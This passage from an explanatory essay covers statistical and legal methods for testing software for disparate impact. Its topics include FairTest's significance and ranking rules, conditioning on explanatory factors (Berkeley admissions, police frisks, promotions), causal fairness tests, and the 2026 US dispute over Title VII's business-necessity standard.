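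A z of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so the courts' threshold is close to FairTest's default. In the agencies' example with 19 hires, z is only about 0.5, compared with about 11 for white Californians and 7 for the whole Staples population. But a large z doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, because z would double if the sample were four times as large and the rates stayed the same.

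### The argument over practical significance

One of the main disputes in *Jones v. City of Boston*, a case about a police department's drug tests, was whether a court should ignore a gap that is real but small. The plaintiffs, all Black, included former officers whom the department had fired after their hair tested positive for cocaine, according to Justia's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston* reports that from 1999 to 2006, the tests were negative for more than 99% of the white people tested and more than 98% of the Black people.

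The trial court ruled for the city because it considered a one-point gap in pass rates too small to be practically significant, according to JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*. The plaintiffs had pointed to failure rates, where the relative gap was much larger. But the judge held that the four-fifths rule applies to selection, not exclusion (Califano and Kappelman, 2012), and Black employees' pass rate was at least 97% of white employees'.

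In 2014 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit rejected the requirement of practical significance. It found that the four-fifths rule could give arbitrary results depending on how high the selection rates were. Under the rule, a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers could dismiss 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones, since 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, as Courthouse News reported. Maatman and Riley (2014) list two further reasons. The court knew of no statute, regulation or case that offered another mathematical measure of practical significance. It also thought that requiring statistical significance would already keep many small disparities out of court, because proving them generally takes a large sample.

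That last reason is much weaker for software. A police department may need years to test a few thousand people, but a large website can easily collect hundreds of thousands of records, enough to make even a half-point gap in prices highly statistically significant. The argument about arbitrary results holds up better. A ratio of pass rates barely changes when a rare harm falls more often on one group, even if the harm is as serious as losing a job.

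Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued for requiring practical significance in disparate-impact cases. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a study of discrimination law and lending algorithms, courts remain somewhat divided on whether plaintiffs must show it. Many institutions nevertheless use thresholds to decide which disparities to investigate, and some commentators have suggested investigating when the ratio of approval rates is below 0.90. That is stricter than the four-fifths rule, but the Boston drug test and the Staples discounts would still pass. A sensible threshold would depend on what is at stake, because a gap that would be tolerable in stapler discounts may be intolerable in dismissals.

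Equivalence testing builds a threshold into the test itself. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap, so a company with very little data will usually pass. Huang and Hooker instead start by assuming the gap is at least as large as the regulator's tolerance, and the company has to show that it is smaller. The company passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". More data makes it easier for a fair company to pass, whereas in an ordinary test it makes even a trivial gap more likely to count against the company.

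Equivalence testing still requires someone to choose the outcome. With a tolerance of 0.80, a ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25 to pass. For white Californians, the ratio of discount rates clearly passes, with a 90% interval of about 0.96 to 0.97, but the ratio of high-price rates clearly fails, with an interval of about 1.6 to 2.0. Huang and Hooker's test compares average prices. If the high price were $10 and the discounted price $9, the poorer group would pay only 0.4% more on average, which would also pass. Because the choice of outcome can change the result, it makes sense to fix all such choices before looking at the data, as Huang and Hooker want auditors to do.

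### How FairTest filters and ranks its findings

FairTest discards subgroups with a corrected p-value above 0.05 and sorts the rest by the lower end of the confidence interval for the effect size. It also reports a subgroup only if the association there is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it.

Sorting by p-value would favour large groups. The whole Staples population would rank above Black men in New York because its p-value is much smaller, although its gap is 0.5 points and theirs is 3.3.

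Sorting by estimated effect would favour small groups, because their estimates vary more. NMI is about four times as high for Black men in New York as for white Californians, but only eight higher-income men in the New York group got the high price. If eight more had, the ratio would have dropped from 4.9 to about 2.5. Because FairTest searches for subgroups with strong associations, sorting by estimate would tend to put those most inflated by chance at the top.

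The lower end of the interval is a cautious estimate because it is roughly the smallest effect that fits the data. It is 0.0051 for white Californians and 0.0040 for Black men in New York, so FairTest lists the Californians first. This ranking can put a severe problem in a small group far down the list. The upper end of the New York interval is 0.0975, nearly five times California's, so the true association there could be much stronger. Developers should also look at the upper ends and collect more data on small groups with wide intervals.

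FairTest has no minimum effect size. Tramèr and colleagues cite the EEOC's guidelines to support counting statistically significant gaps that are too small to violate the four-fifths rule, but the guidelines also require practical significance. A company that wants to exclude trivial associations has to set its own minimum.

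## Explanatory factors: when an association is accounted for

A developer who finds an association large enough to matter must still check whether an acceptable difference between the groups explains it. FairTest does this by comparing people who are alike in an explanatory factor, E, and then combining the comparisons. Choosing E is harder than the arithmetic, which is simple, because the wrong factor can hide a real disparity or make one appear where none exists.

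### Comparing like with like

For a yes-or-no output, the conditional difference between two groups, s₁ and s₂, is:

Conditional difference = Σ w(e) [Pr(o | s₁, e) − Pr(o | s₂, e)]

The developer sorts people by their value of E, measures the gap between the groups at each value e, and averages the gaps using weights w(e) that add up to 1. A common weight is the share of all people who have the value e. Mutual information is averaged over the values of E in the same way.

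If a developer adds a factor to E after a first round, FairTest recalculates the association for the subgroups it has already found. If the factor is in E from the start, FairTest also uses the conditional measure when it searches for subgroups.

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) sets a stricter standard, conditional parity, which requires the outcome to be statistically independent of the protected attribute among people with the same value of the explanatory factor E. A conditional difference of zero doesn't guarantee this, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Several well-known definitions of fairness are special cases of conditional parity, so choosing E amounts to choosing a definition of fairness. With no factor, conditional parity requires equal rates for whole groups. If the factor is the true outcome, such as whether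 a borrower would repay, it requires equal error rates.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example of conditioning comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The records list the sex and admission decision for 4,425 applicants to six departments. Tramèr and colleagues ran FairTest on this data with the department as the explanatory factor, E. The table shows the results for the 2,213 applicants in the half they kept for testing, with the last four departments combined.

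| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51 of 60 (85%) | 269 of 430 (63%) |
| B | 7 of 10 (70%) | 176 of 269 (65%) |
| C to F | 237 of 840 (28%) | 178 of 604 (29%) |
| All | 295 of 910 (32%) | 623 of 1,303 (48%) |

Overall, the university admitted 32% of the women and 48% of the men. When FairTest compared applicants to the same department, it found no significant gap for the departments taken together (p = 0.798). Only Department A had a significant gap, and it favoured women.

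This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. It occurred here because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Departments A and B admitted 65% of their applicants, and 54% of the men applied to them. The other four departments admitted only 29%, and 92% of the women applied to those. Women's overall admission rate was therefore much lower than men's, even though women did about as well as men, or better, in each department.

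The women's advantage depends on how we weight the three rows. It is 4.7 percentage points if we weight them by their shares of all applicants. It grows to 7.8 points if we weight them by where the men applied, because so many men applied to department A, and shrinks to 0.4 points if we weight them by where the women applied. The last figure is the most relevant to whether the men's admission rates would have helped the women who applied, and it shows that they would have made almost no difference.

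These results don't prove that every department treated women fairly. The 95% confidence interval for FairTest's conditional difference runs from 4 points in the men's favour to 11 in the women's. Only ten women in the test data applied to department B, so the interval for that department is too wide to be much use, running from 42 points in the men's favour to 37 in the women's. The gap in department A doesn't show in the combined figure, so developers should also read the results for each value of E.

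### How much of a gap a factor explains

In 2011 the computer scientists Indrė Žliobaitė, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed dividing a gap into a part that a factor explains and a part that it doesn't. The explained part is:

Explained difference = Σ P*(e) [Pr(e | s₁) − Pr(e | s₂)]

P*(e) is the average of the two groups' success rates at the value e. The formula gives the gap we would expect if both groups had this rate at each value and differed only in how often each value occurred. For the three rows of the Berkeley table, the explained difference is 19.5 points in the men's favour. The actual gap was 15.4 points, so the unexplained part is 4.1 points in the women's favour.

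Žliobaitė and her colleagues argued that developers who train a model on past decisions should remove only the unexplained part of a gap. Removing all of it can cause discrimination in the opposite direction. Suppose Berkeley had raised women's overall admission rate to 48% without changing departments A and B or admitting fewer men. The other four departments would have had to admit 45% of their female applicants but only 29% of their male applicants.

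A factor often explains only part of a gap. In the census data that the three researchers used, men worked an average of 42.4 hours a week, about 16% more than women's 36.4. But men's average income was $30,400, 2.8 times women's $10,900. If pay rose in proportion to hours, the difference in hours would account for only a small part of the difference in income.

The researchers adjusted the training data separately for each value of the factor to remove the unexplained part, either by relabelling some people or by resampling, which changed how often people appeared. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) criticised these methods for not checking whether it was meaningful to divide people by the chosen factor. After relabelling, discrimination remained in 97 of 376 subgroups in the Adult census data and in 4 of 12 in a Dutch census. After resampling, it remained in 108 of the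 Adult subgroups and 8 of the Dutch ones. Correcting for one factor after another can also fail, because each correction can disturb the balance for the others.

### Past taste and film recommendations

Tramèr and colleagues found a gap in the quality of film recommendations that users' earlier choices seemed to explain. They trained a recommender on a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 users, and had it recommend 50 new films to each user. They measured a film's quality by its average rating among all users. By this measure, men got slightly better recommendations than women (a correlation of 0.02), and older users got better ones than younger users (0.10).

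Some genres, such as horror and comedy, consistently get lower ratings than documentaries and dramas, but recommending horror films to a horror fan does the fan no harm. Tramèr and colleagues didn't know how users would have rated the 50 films recommended to them, so they looked at the films those users had already rated. They split users by whether those films had above-average or below-average scores, and used this split as the explanatory factor E. The gender gap was no longer significant, and the correlation with age fell to 0.04. They concluded that differences in taste could explain the associations and that not every association is a bug.

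This is plausible, but it assumes that past viewing is a fair record of taste. If an earlier recommender had steered women towards worse films, their viewing histories would reflect that, and conditioning on the histories would hide the harm. Asking users whether they enjoyed the recommendations would be better evidence. The division into two groups is also coarse, so finer differences in taste might account for the remaining correlation with age.

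### Explaining and justifying

A factor explains a gap if the gap disappears among people who are alike in that factor. It justifies the gap only if there is a good reason to let the factor affect the outcome. At Berkeley, choice of department explains why women had a lower admission rate, but not why the departments most women applied to had so few places per applicant. If the university had expanded the departments that men preferred and neglected the others, the admissions figures could have looked the same. Comparing men and women within each department would still have helped, by shifting attention from the admissions committees to the allocation of places.

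Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, give the example of a technology company that requires its software engineers to have a computer science degree. The requirement will exclude a larger share of Black applicants, but it has a good justification because the degree teaches skills that engineers use. Including the degree in E would make the gap disappear, but the same would happen with Duke Power's unjustified diploma requirement. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires the legal question of business necessity.

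### Tainted factors

The problem is worse when discrimination has shaped the factor itself. Suppose a company employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally able. A manager rates 60% of the men highly but only 40% of the women. The company then promotes half of the highly rated employees and a tenth of the others, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated highly | 600 | 400 |
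| Promoted from this group | 300 | 200 |
| Not rated highly | 400 | 600 |
| Promoted from this group | 40 | 60 |
| All promoted | 340 (34%) | 260 (26%) |

Women's promotion rate is 8 points lower than men's. If a developer uses the rating as the explanatory factor E, the gap disappears, because men and women with the same rating have the same chance of promotion. The test finds no unwarranted association, even though the manager's bias caused the whole disparity.

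As with the shop's loyalty programme and the call centre, the groups differ in E, and people with the same E have the same chance of a good outcome. No analysis of S, O and E alone can show whether the manager's ratings are biased. The developer needs other evidence, such as sales figures or a second rating from someone who doesn't know the employee's sex. Testing a proposed factor as an output before using it as E also helps. With the rating as O, the test would find a gap of 20 points, which the company should investigate before relying on the ratings.

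Conditioning on a tainted factor can also make a fair decision look biased. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women deserve promotion. Their manager gives high ratings to all 500 deserving men and 100 other men, but to only 400 women, all of them deserving. A separate panel ignores the ratings and promotes exactly the people who deserve it, so its promotion rate is 50% for each sex. With the rating as E, however, the test compares men and women within each rating level. Among highly rated people, the panel promoted 100% of the women and 83% of the men. Among everyone else, it promoted 17% of the women and none of the men. The panel therefore appears to favour women by 17 percentage points at both levels.

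### Controlling for too little or too much

An analysis has omitted-variable bias when it leaves out a relevant factor, as a comparison of Berkeley's overall admission rates does. It has included-variable bias when it controls for a factor that is related to the protected attribute but irrelevant to the purpose of the decision. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Goel and colleagues, 2018) introduces risk-adjusted regression to deal with both problems when a decision has a clear, measurable aim.

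Researchers analyzed 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk people they have stopped if they believe those people are carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no frisk, were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. When the researchers controlled for almost everything officers had recorded before the frisk, which statisticians call a kitchen-sink regression, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

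Many of the recorded circumstances were poor reasons for a frisk. "Furtive movements", for example, correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Risk-adjusted regression replaces the list of circumstances with a single number, μ, the estimated probability that a frisk would find a weapon:

Pr(frisk) = logit⁻¹(θ_race + g(μ))

The function g describes how the decision depends on risk, θ_race captures differences between racial groups at the same level of risk, and logit⁻¹ converts the total into a probability. To estimate μ, Jung and colleagues trained a model on the people officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, then applied it to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. This method uses all the recorded circumstances, but only to the extent that they help predict weapons. In FairTest's terms, the kitchen-sink regression puts every circumstance into E, whereas risk-adjusted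 regression puts only the predicted risk there.

Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of being frisked as white people at the same level of risk. This disparity was larger than the one in the raw figures because an estimated 2.7% of the white people whom officers stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. When the researchers also controlled for the police precinct and type of location, the odds ratio remained 2.0 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people.

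The researchers checked their method on simulated stops in which race had no direct effect on the decision to frisk. The kitchen-sink regression, with its long list of controls, found similar frisk rates for the three groups, which is the correct result for a test of disparate treatment. But the true risk-adjusted ratios were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because the simulated decisions still depended on circumstances that were related to race and didn't match the risk. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these ratios almost exactly. A long list of controls can therefore be suitable when testing for disparate treatment but misleading when testing for disparate impact.

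Officers may also have noticed things they didn't record, such as how a person answered questions. To check whether this could explain the results, the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people still faced higher odds of a frisk than white people at the same risk.

The method also needs a trustworthy measure of success. Whether a frisk found a weapon is fairly clear, but job performance is harder to measure. If the company in the promotion example used its manager's ratings, the manager's bias would enter μ and could hide the gap again. Averaging across levels of risk can also cause trouble. Hispanic people were more likely than Black people to be frisked at low risk but less likely at high risk, so which group fared worse overall depends on how the researcher weights those levels.

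Grossman and colleagues used risk adjustment to study about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk. The researchers also identified search rules under which officers would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. Identifying such rules helps answer the legal question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

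Huang and Hooker found a disparity that remained after they controlled for legitimate factors. In their data on 34 Illinois car insurers, people in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than people in white zip codes with comparable risk. The data described areas rather than individual customers, so they presented the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

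To test whether the insurers' rating factors were acting as proxies, they also compared a factor's coefficient in regressions with and without the protected attribute. A large shift suggests that the factor had been carrying information about that attribute. They found statistically significant shifts for all 34 insurers, and 16 of these also exceeded their threshold. A developer could use a similar comparison to check a candidate for E, although a factor can be a proxy and still have a legitimate use.

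### Association and causation

*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) argued that testers should look for causal effects instead of associations. It gave the example of a bank that lends to a random 30% of its purple applicants and to the 30% of its green applicants with the most savings. The bank approves both groups at the same rate but uses a different rule for each. Slides for the paper's conference talk cite FairTest beside the words "Correlation does not measure causation".

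A developer using FairTest could detect this bank's behaviour by treating savings as a contextual attribute. Suppose savings are distributed the same way in both groups. Among the 30% of applicants with the most savings, the bank approves every green applicant but only 30% of purple ones. Among the rest, it approves no green applicants and 30% of purple ones. Adding savings to E and looking only at the conditional difference would not reveal this, because the 70-point gap favouring green applicants among 30% of applicants exactly cancels the 30-point gap favouring purple applicants among the other 70%.

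Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that tests for causal effects directly. It generates inputs to a program, changes a protected attribute and checks whether the output changes. The program's causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which the output changes. They tested a decision tree trained to produce similar outcomes for men and women, and found that changing only gender altered the output for more than 11% of people.

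But this kind of test can miss a disparate impact for the same reason that fake profiles can. Staples' pricing rule would have had a causal discrimination score of zero for income. The same problem arises with Amazon's same-day delivery service, a prominent example in Galhotra and colleagues' own work. In 2016, the service excluded some minority neighbourhoods. Amazon's software didn't explicitly use race, but its decisions correlated with race because other inputs did.

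Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for discrimination measured on a limited set of inputs, such as a company's actual customers, and they agree that measuring it is important. Disparate impact includes harm through proxies, so an association among those customers can matter even if the program never uses the protected attribute.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, combined the two approaches in a definition of fairness. People who differ only in a protected attribute should receive the same prediction, and predictions should differ between groups no more than the groups' other characteristics justify. Redlining, in which banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods, meets the first requirement if a bank treats all residents of a neighbourhood alike. It can still violate the second if the excluded neighbourhoods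 have more non-white residents and the bank has no adequate reason for excluding them. Žliobaitė acknowledged that it is very hard to determine how large a difference is justified.

### Permissible and impermissible paths

Some causal methods try to split a disparity into the parts produced by different causal paths. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does this for software that scores résumés. It treats education and work experience as qualifications through which sex or race could permissibly affect a score, and names and addresses as impermissible proxies.

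Let O be the score, s₁ male and s₂ female. W stands for all the characteristics through which sex can affect the score, including qualifications and proxies. O(s₁, W(s₂)) is the score an applicant would receive as a man if those characteristics remained as they would be for a woman. The effects are:

Total effect = average O(s₁) − average O(s₂)

Direct effect = average O(s₁, W(s₂)) − average O(s₂)

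Indirect effect = average O(s₁) − average O(s₁, W(s₂))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Suppose the average score for women is 60 and would be 61 if only their sex changed. It would be 64 if their qualifications also changed to those they would have had as men, 63 if their names and addresses changed instead, and 67 if their qualifications, names and addresses all changed. The total effect is 7 points, of which 1 is direct and 6 are indirect.

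The qualifications contribute 3 points if they change before the names and addresses, and 4 points if they change afterwards. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 3.5 points for qualifications and 2.5 for proxies. Separating the contributions can reveal effects that cancel out in the total, as direct and indirect effects did in 6 of the 120 cases in their audit of AI résumé screeners.

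These calculations depend on a causal model of how the characteristics affect one another. Yu and colleagues built their résumés from population statistics, so they controlled how the characteristics were related. An employer with ordinary applicant records would have to make assumptions about those relationships, and unrecorded causes could make the estimates wrong.

Someone also has to decide which paths are permissible. Education counts as a permissible path in this audit, but Duke Power's diploma requirement was unlawful. Yu and colleagues treated an applicant's state as a proxy, but an employer might have a good reason to consider location for some jobs. They acknowledge that classifying a path is a normative decision and that other settings may require a different one. In the promotion example, a path-specific analysis could show that the entire effect of sex on promotion passed through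 the manager's ratings, but the company would need other evidence to conclude that the ratings were unfair.

### Which effect of race?

Researchers also disagree about what should change when they estimate the effect of race. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) gives the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to charge the person. An all-else-equal comparison changes only the person's race in the file, so the Black person and the white person might both have been arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn.

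A within-race comparison lets other characteristics differ between the groups as they do in society. It might compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a white person arrested on the Upper East Side, a high-income and largely white part of Manhattan. Researchers can also hold some characteristics fixed and let others vary, for example by comparing people with the same criminal record but from different neighbourhoods.

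Some scholars argue that racial discrimination cannot be a causal effect of race in this framework, because holding everything else equal removes much of what makes a racial category socially meaningful. Leavitt replies that a causal comparison doesn't have to hold everything else equal. The within-race comparison is also a well-defined effect on the decision-maker, which researchers can estimate from a randomised experiment.

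The choice of which effect to estimate can determine whether a study finds discrimination. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect showed such a preference.

Developers make a similar choice when they select E, although FairTest measures associations in existing records rather than causal effects in an experiment. With no explanatory factor, the test compares groups with all their differences in place. Each factor added to E removes one of those differences from the comparison.

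## How strong a justification the law requires

A developer using FairTest can put any factor into E, but an American employer must justify a practice that has a disparate impact. Under Title VII, the practice must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither phrase. Federal regulators have traditionally expected evidence that a practice predicts job performance. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that a rational business purpose is enough, and former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publicly disagreed.

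### Evidence that a test predicts performance

The Supreme Court examined an employer's evidence closely in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill in North Carolina required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass two tests of general ability. Shortly before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to check the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study in which mill officials compared the test scores of 105 employees with their supervisors' rankings.

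The Court found the study inadequate. Scores matched rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others, and nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. The employees in the study were experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, while the applicants were younger and less experienced, and many were not white. The Court required employers to show, by professionally acceptable methods, that a test predicts important parts of the work. Its criticism of the rankings would also apply to a hiring model trained on managers' ratings.

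The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, set out a detailed procedure, called validation, for producing this evidence. Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict important elements of the work, such as accidents or sales. Content validation shows that a test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation shows that a test measures an underlying characteristic, such as leadership, that matters for doing the job well.

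Under the Guidelines, a criterion-related study should generally show a correlation that is significant at the 0.05 level. There is no minimum correlation, so a company with thousands of employees could meet this standard with a test that predicts very little. But a weak correlation from a very large study gets closer review if the test also has a large adverse impact, so the strength of justification required depends partly on the amount of harm.

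### The Justice Department's opinion

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The office answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) rejects the validation rules in the Guidelines and proposes a much narrower reading of the statute.

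EEO Leaders, which HR Dive describes as a group of about a dozen former federal officials, published a rebuttal on 1 July. Two former EEOC chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, belong to the group. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarised the rebuttal in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

The office starts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this guarantee forbids purposeful discrimination but doesn't invalidate a neutral law merely because it affects one race more than another. The office reads the original text of Title VII similarly, because it prohibits discrimination "because of" race and other traits. EEO Leaders reply that since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. That provision also contains the words "because of", so the 1964 text doesn't settle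 the question. The 1991 text is much clearer, because Congress added disparate impact and its three-step proof to the statute that year.

### The pressure to balance by race

The office's central claim is that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to balance their workforces by race. The government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and the office concludes that the government may not pressure employers to do so either.

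Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion tests at the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. No Black candidate scored high enough for the posts then open. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had scored well sued the city.

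The firefighters won, five votes to four. The Court held that an employer may not take such a step without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates did not provide one, because New Haven would have been liable only if the exams were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

EEO Leaders object that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine pressures employers to decide by race. They also criticise the office for relying on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, when the majority had already worked out how the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact fit together. Burrows points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law prohibits only unjustified disparate impact.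 The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, likewise argues in its 2026 explainer on the office's opinion that a statistical disparity alone is never enough for liability.

The phrase "effects alone" therefore misdescribes the statute. It is more accurate for an employer who cannot afford a validation study, because an unvalidated procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory under the Guidelines. The office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. Some employers may well prefer to adjust their numbers instead. But *Ricci* made that risky, and the case involved only one city's decision, so it doesn't show how often employers do this.

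This dispute also affects developers who search for a less discriminatory model. The office argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by choosing, among equally accurate models, the one with the smallest racial gap. Yet the office also accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less impact, and it is hard to see how an employer could comply without considering impact. The *Ricci* majority was more permissive, at least before a test is in use, saying that employers may consider how to design the test to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

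### Impact as evidence of intent

When one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, government lawyers look for another plausible reading that avoids them. The office adopts Scalia's suggestion that disparate impact could serve as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would not have to prove what a manager was thinking, but the practice would have to reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

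The office finds support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that law to cover discriminatory results, but the Court held that it imposes liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. EEO Leaders reply that *Callais* arose from deliberate, race-based drawing of congressional districts and gives no basis for narrowing employment rules. The facts were different, but the Court narrowed a law about results in much the way the office proposes, so its current members might be receptive to the argument.

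*Griggs* is a bigger obstacle, because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The office calls that finding controversial, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced its new test. Those facts make intent plausible, but the Court said Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

An intent-based reading would exclude many of the cases FairTest was built to detect. A model that learns a proxy from old records can create a large disparity without anyone intending it. If the developer knows about the disparity and keeps the model, a court might infer intent, but under the office's reading the employer could usually answer by giving an ordinary business reason.

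### A rational purpose

The office would require employers to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job related. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The presumption covers both kinds of requirement the Court struck down in *Griggs*, a diploma and aptitude tests, but a plaintiff could still try to show that a particular requirement was arbitrary.

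To support this reading, the office cites *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court said that housing authorities and developers need leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The office adds that "necessary" can mean merely useful, as the Court held in 1819 when it interpreted the powers of Congress. EEO Leaders say the presumption contradicts Title VII and the Court's precedents, and would encourage employers to use selection criteria without showing that they are related to the job.

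The statute better supports the former officials' position. It requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that burden. Federal age discrimination law has a separate, weaker defence, which lets an employer rely on a "reasonable" factor other than age. If "business necessity" meant only a reasonable purpose, the two standards would be much the same even though Congress used different words.

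The office would also make the other two steps harder for plaintiffs. They would have to allege specific facts about causation at the start of a lawsuit, and any alternative they proposed would have to work just as well at no greater cost or burden. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win. The National Women's Law Center objects that the office interprets an employment law using a housing case and *Wards Cove*, parts of which Congress overturned in 1991. The office anticipates the objection about *Wards Cove* and correctly says that Congress left the requirement of specific causation in place.

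### One strength test under both readings

Burrows describes a settlement that the EEOC obtained in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of their results on a screening test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully.

Suppose a delivery company requires applicants to pass a strength test. Of the 500 men and 500 women who apply, 400 men (80%) and 250 women (50%) pass. The company interviews everyone who passes and nobody who fails. With sex as S and the interview as O, the test for unwarranted associations gives a gap of 30 percentage points.

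Before making the strength test a requirement, the company had given it to 300 recruits, hired them regardless of score and measured their performance for a year. The correlation between score and performance was 0.05. If there were no real relationship, a sample of 300 would show a correlation at least this far from zero about 39% of the time. The study therefore does not validate the strength test under the Guidelines. A developer who follows the Guidelines would leave the test result out of E, and the 30-point gap would be an unwarranted association.

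The Office of Legal Counsel's reading leads to the opposite answer. Drivers lift heavy parcels, so a strength test has a plausible connection to the job. The study doesn't rule out a weak relationship, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.16. A developer who accepts this justification would put the test result into E. Men and women with the same result have the same chance of an interview, so the gap disappears. The two analyses use the same data and method and differ only in the standard for admitting a factor to E.

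If the correlation had been 0.30, the strength test would be well justified on either reading, and the dispute would move to alternatives. Suppose the company could instead have applicants unload a van. This trial predicts performance as well as the strength test does, and 75% of men and 70% of women pass it, but it costs $40 more per applicant. Under the office's approach, the company could refuse the trial because of the cost. Courts have also treated cost as relevant, but Title VII sets no dollar limit, and a judge might well find that reducing the gap from 30 points to 5 is worth $40 per applicant.

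### What federal agencies have changed

The June opinion followed more than a year of federal retreat from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The following month Lucas announced that the EEOC would not investigate or sue over neutral practices merely because they had unequal outcomes. Seyfarth also reports that the agency removed several documents about AI and civil rights law from its website. Its deadline for dealing with pending charges based solely on disparate impact was 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*.

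In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. Victims of an unintended disparity could not turn to private lawsuits under Title VI instead, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce such rules.

The EEOC has also been withdrawing its guidance. In July 2026 it rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and proposed ending annual workforce reports. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

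The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements.

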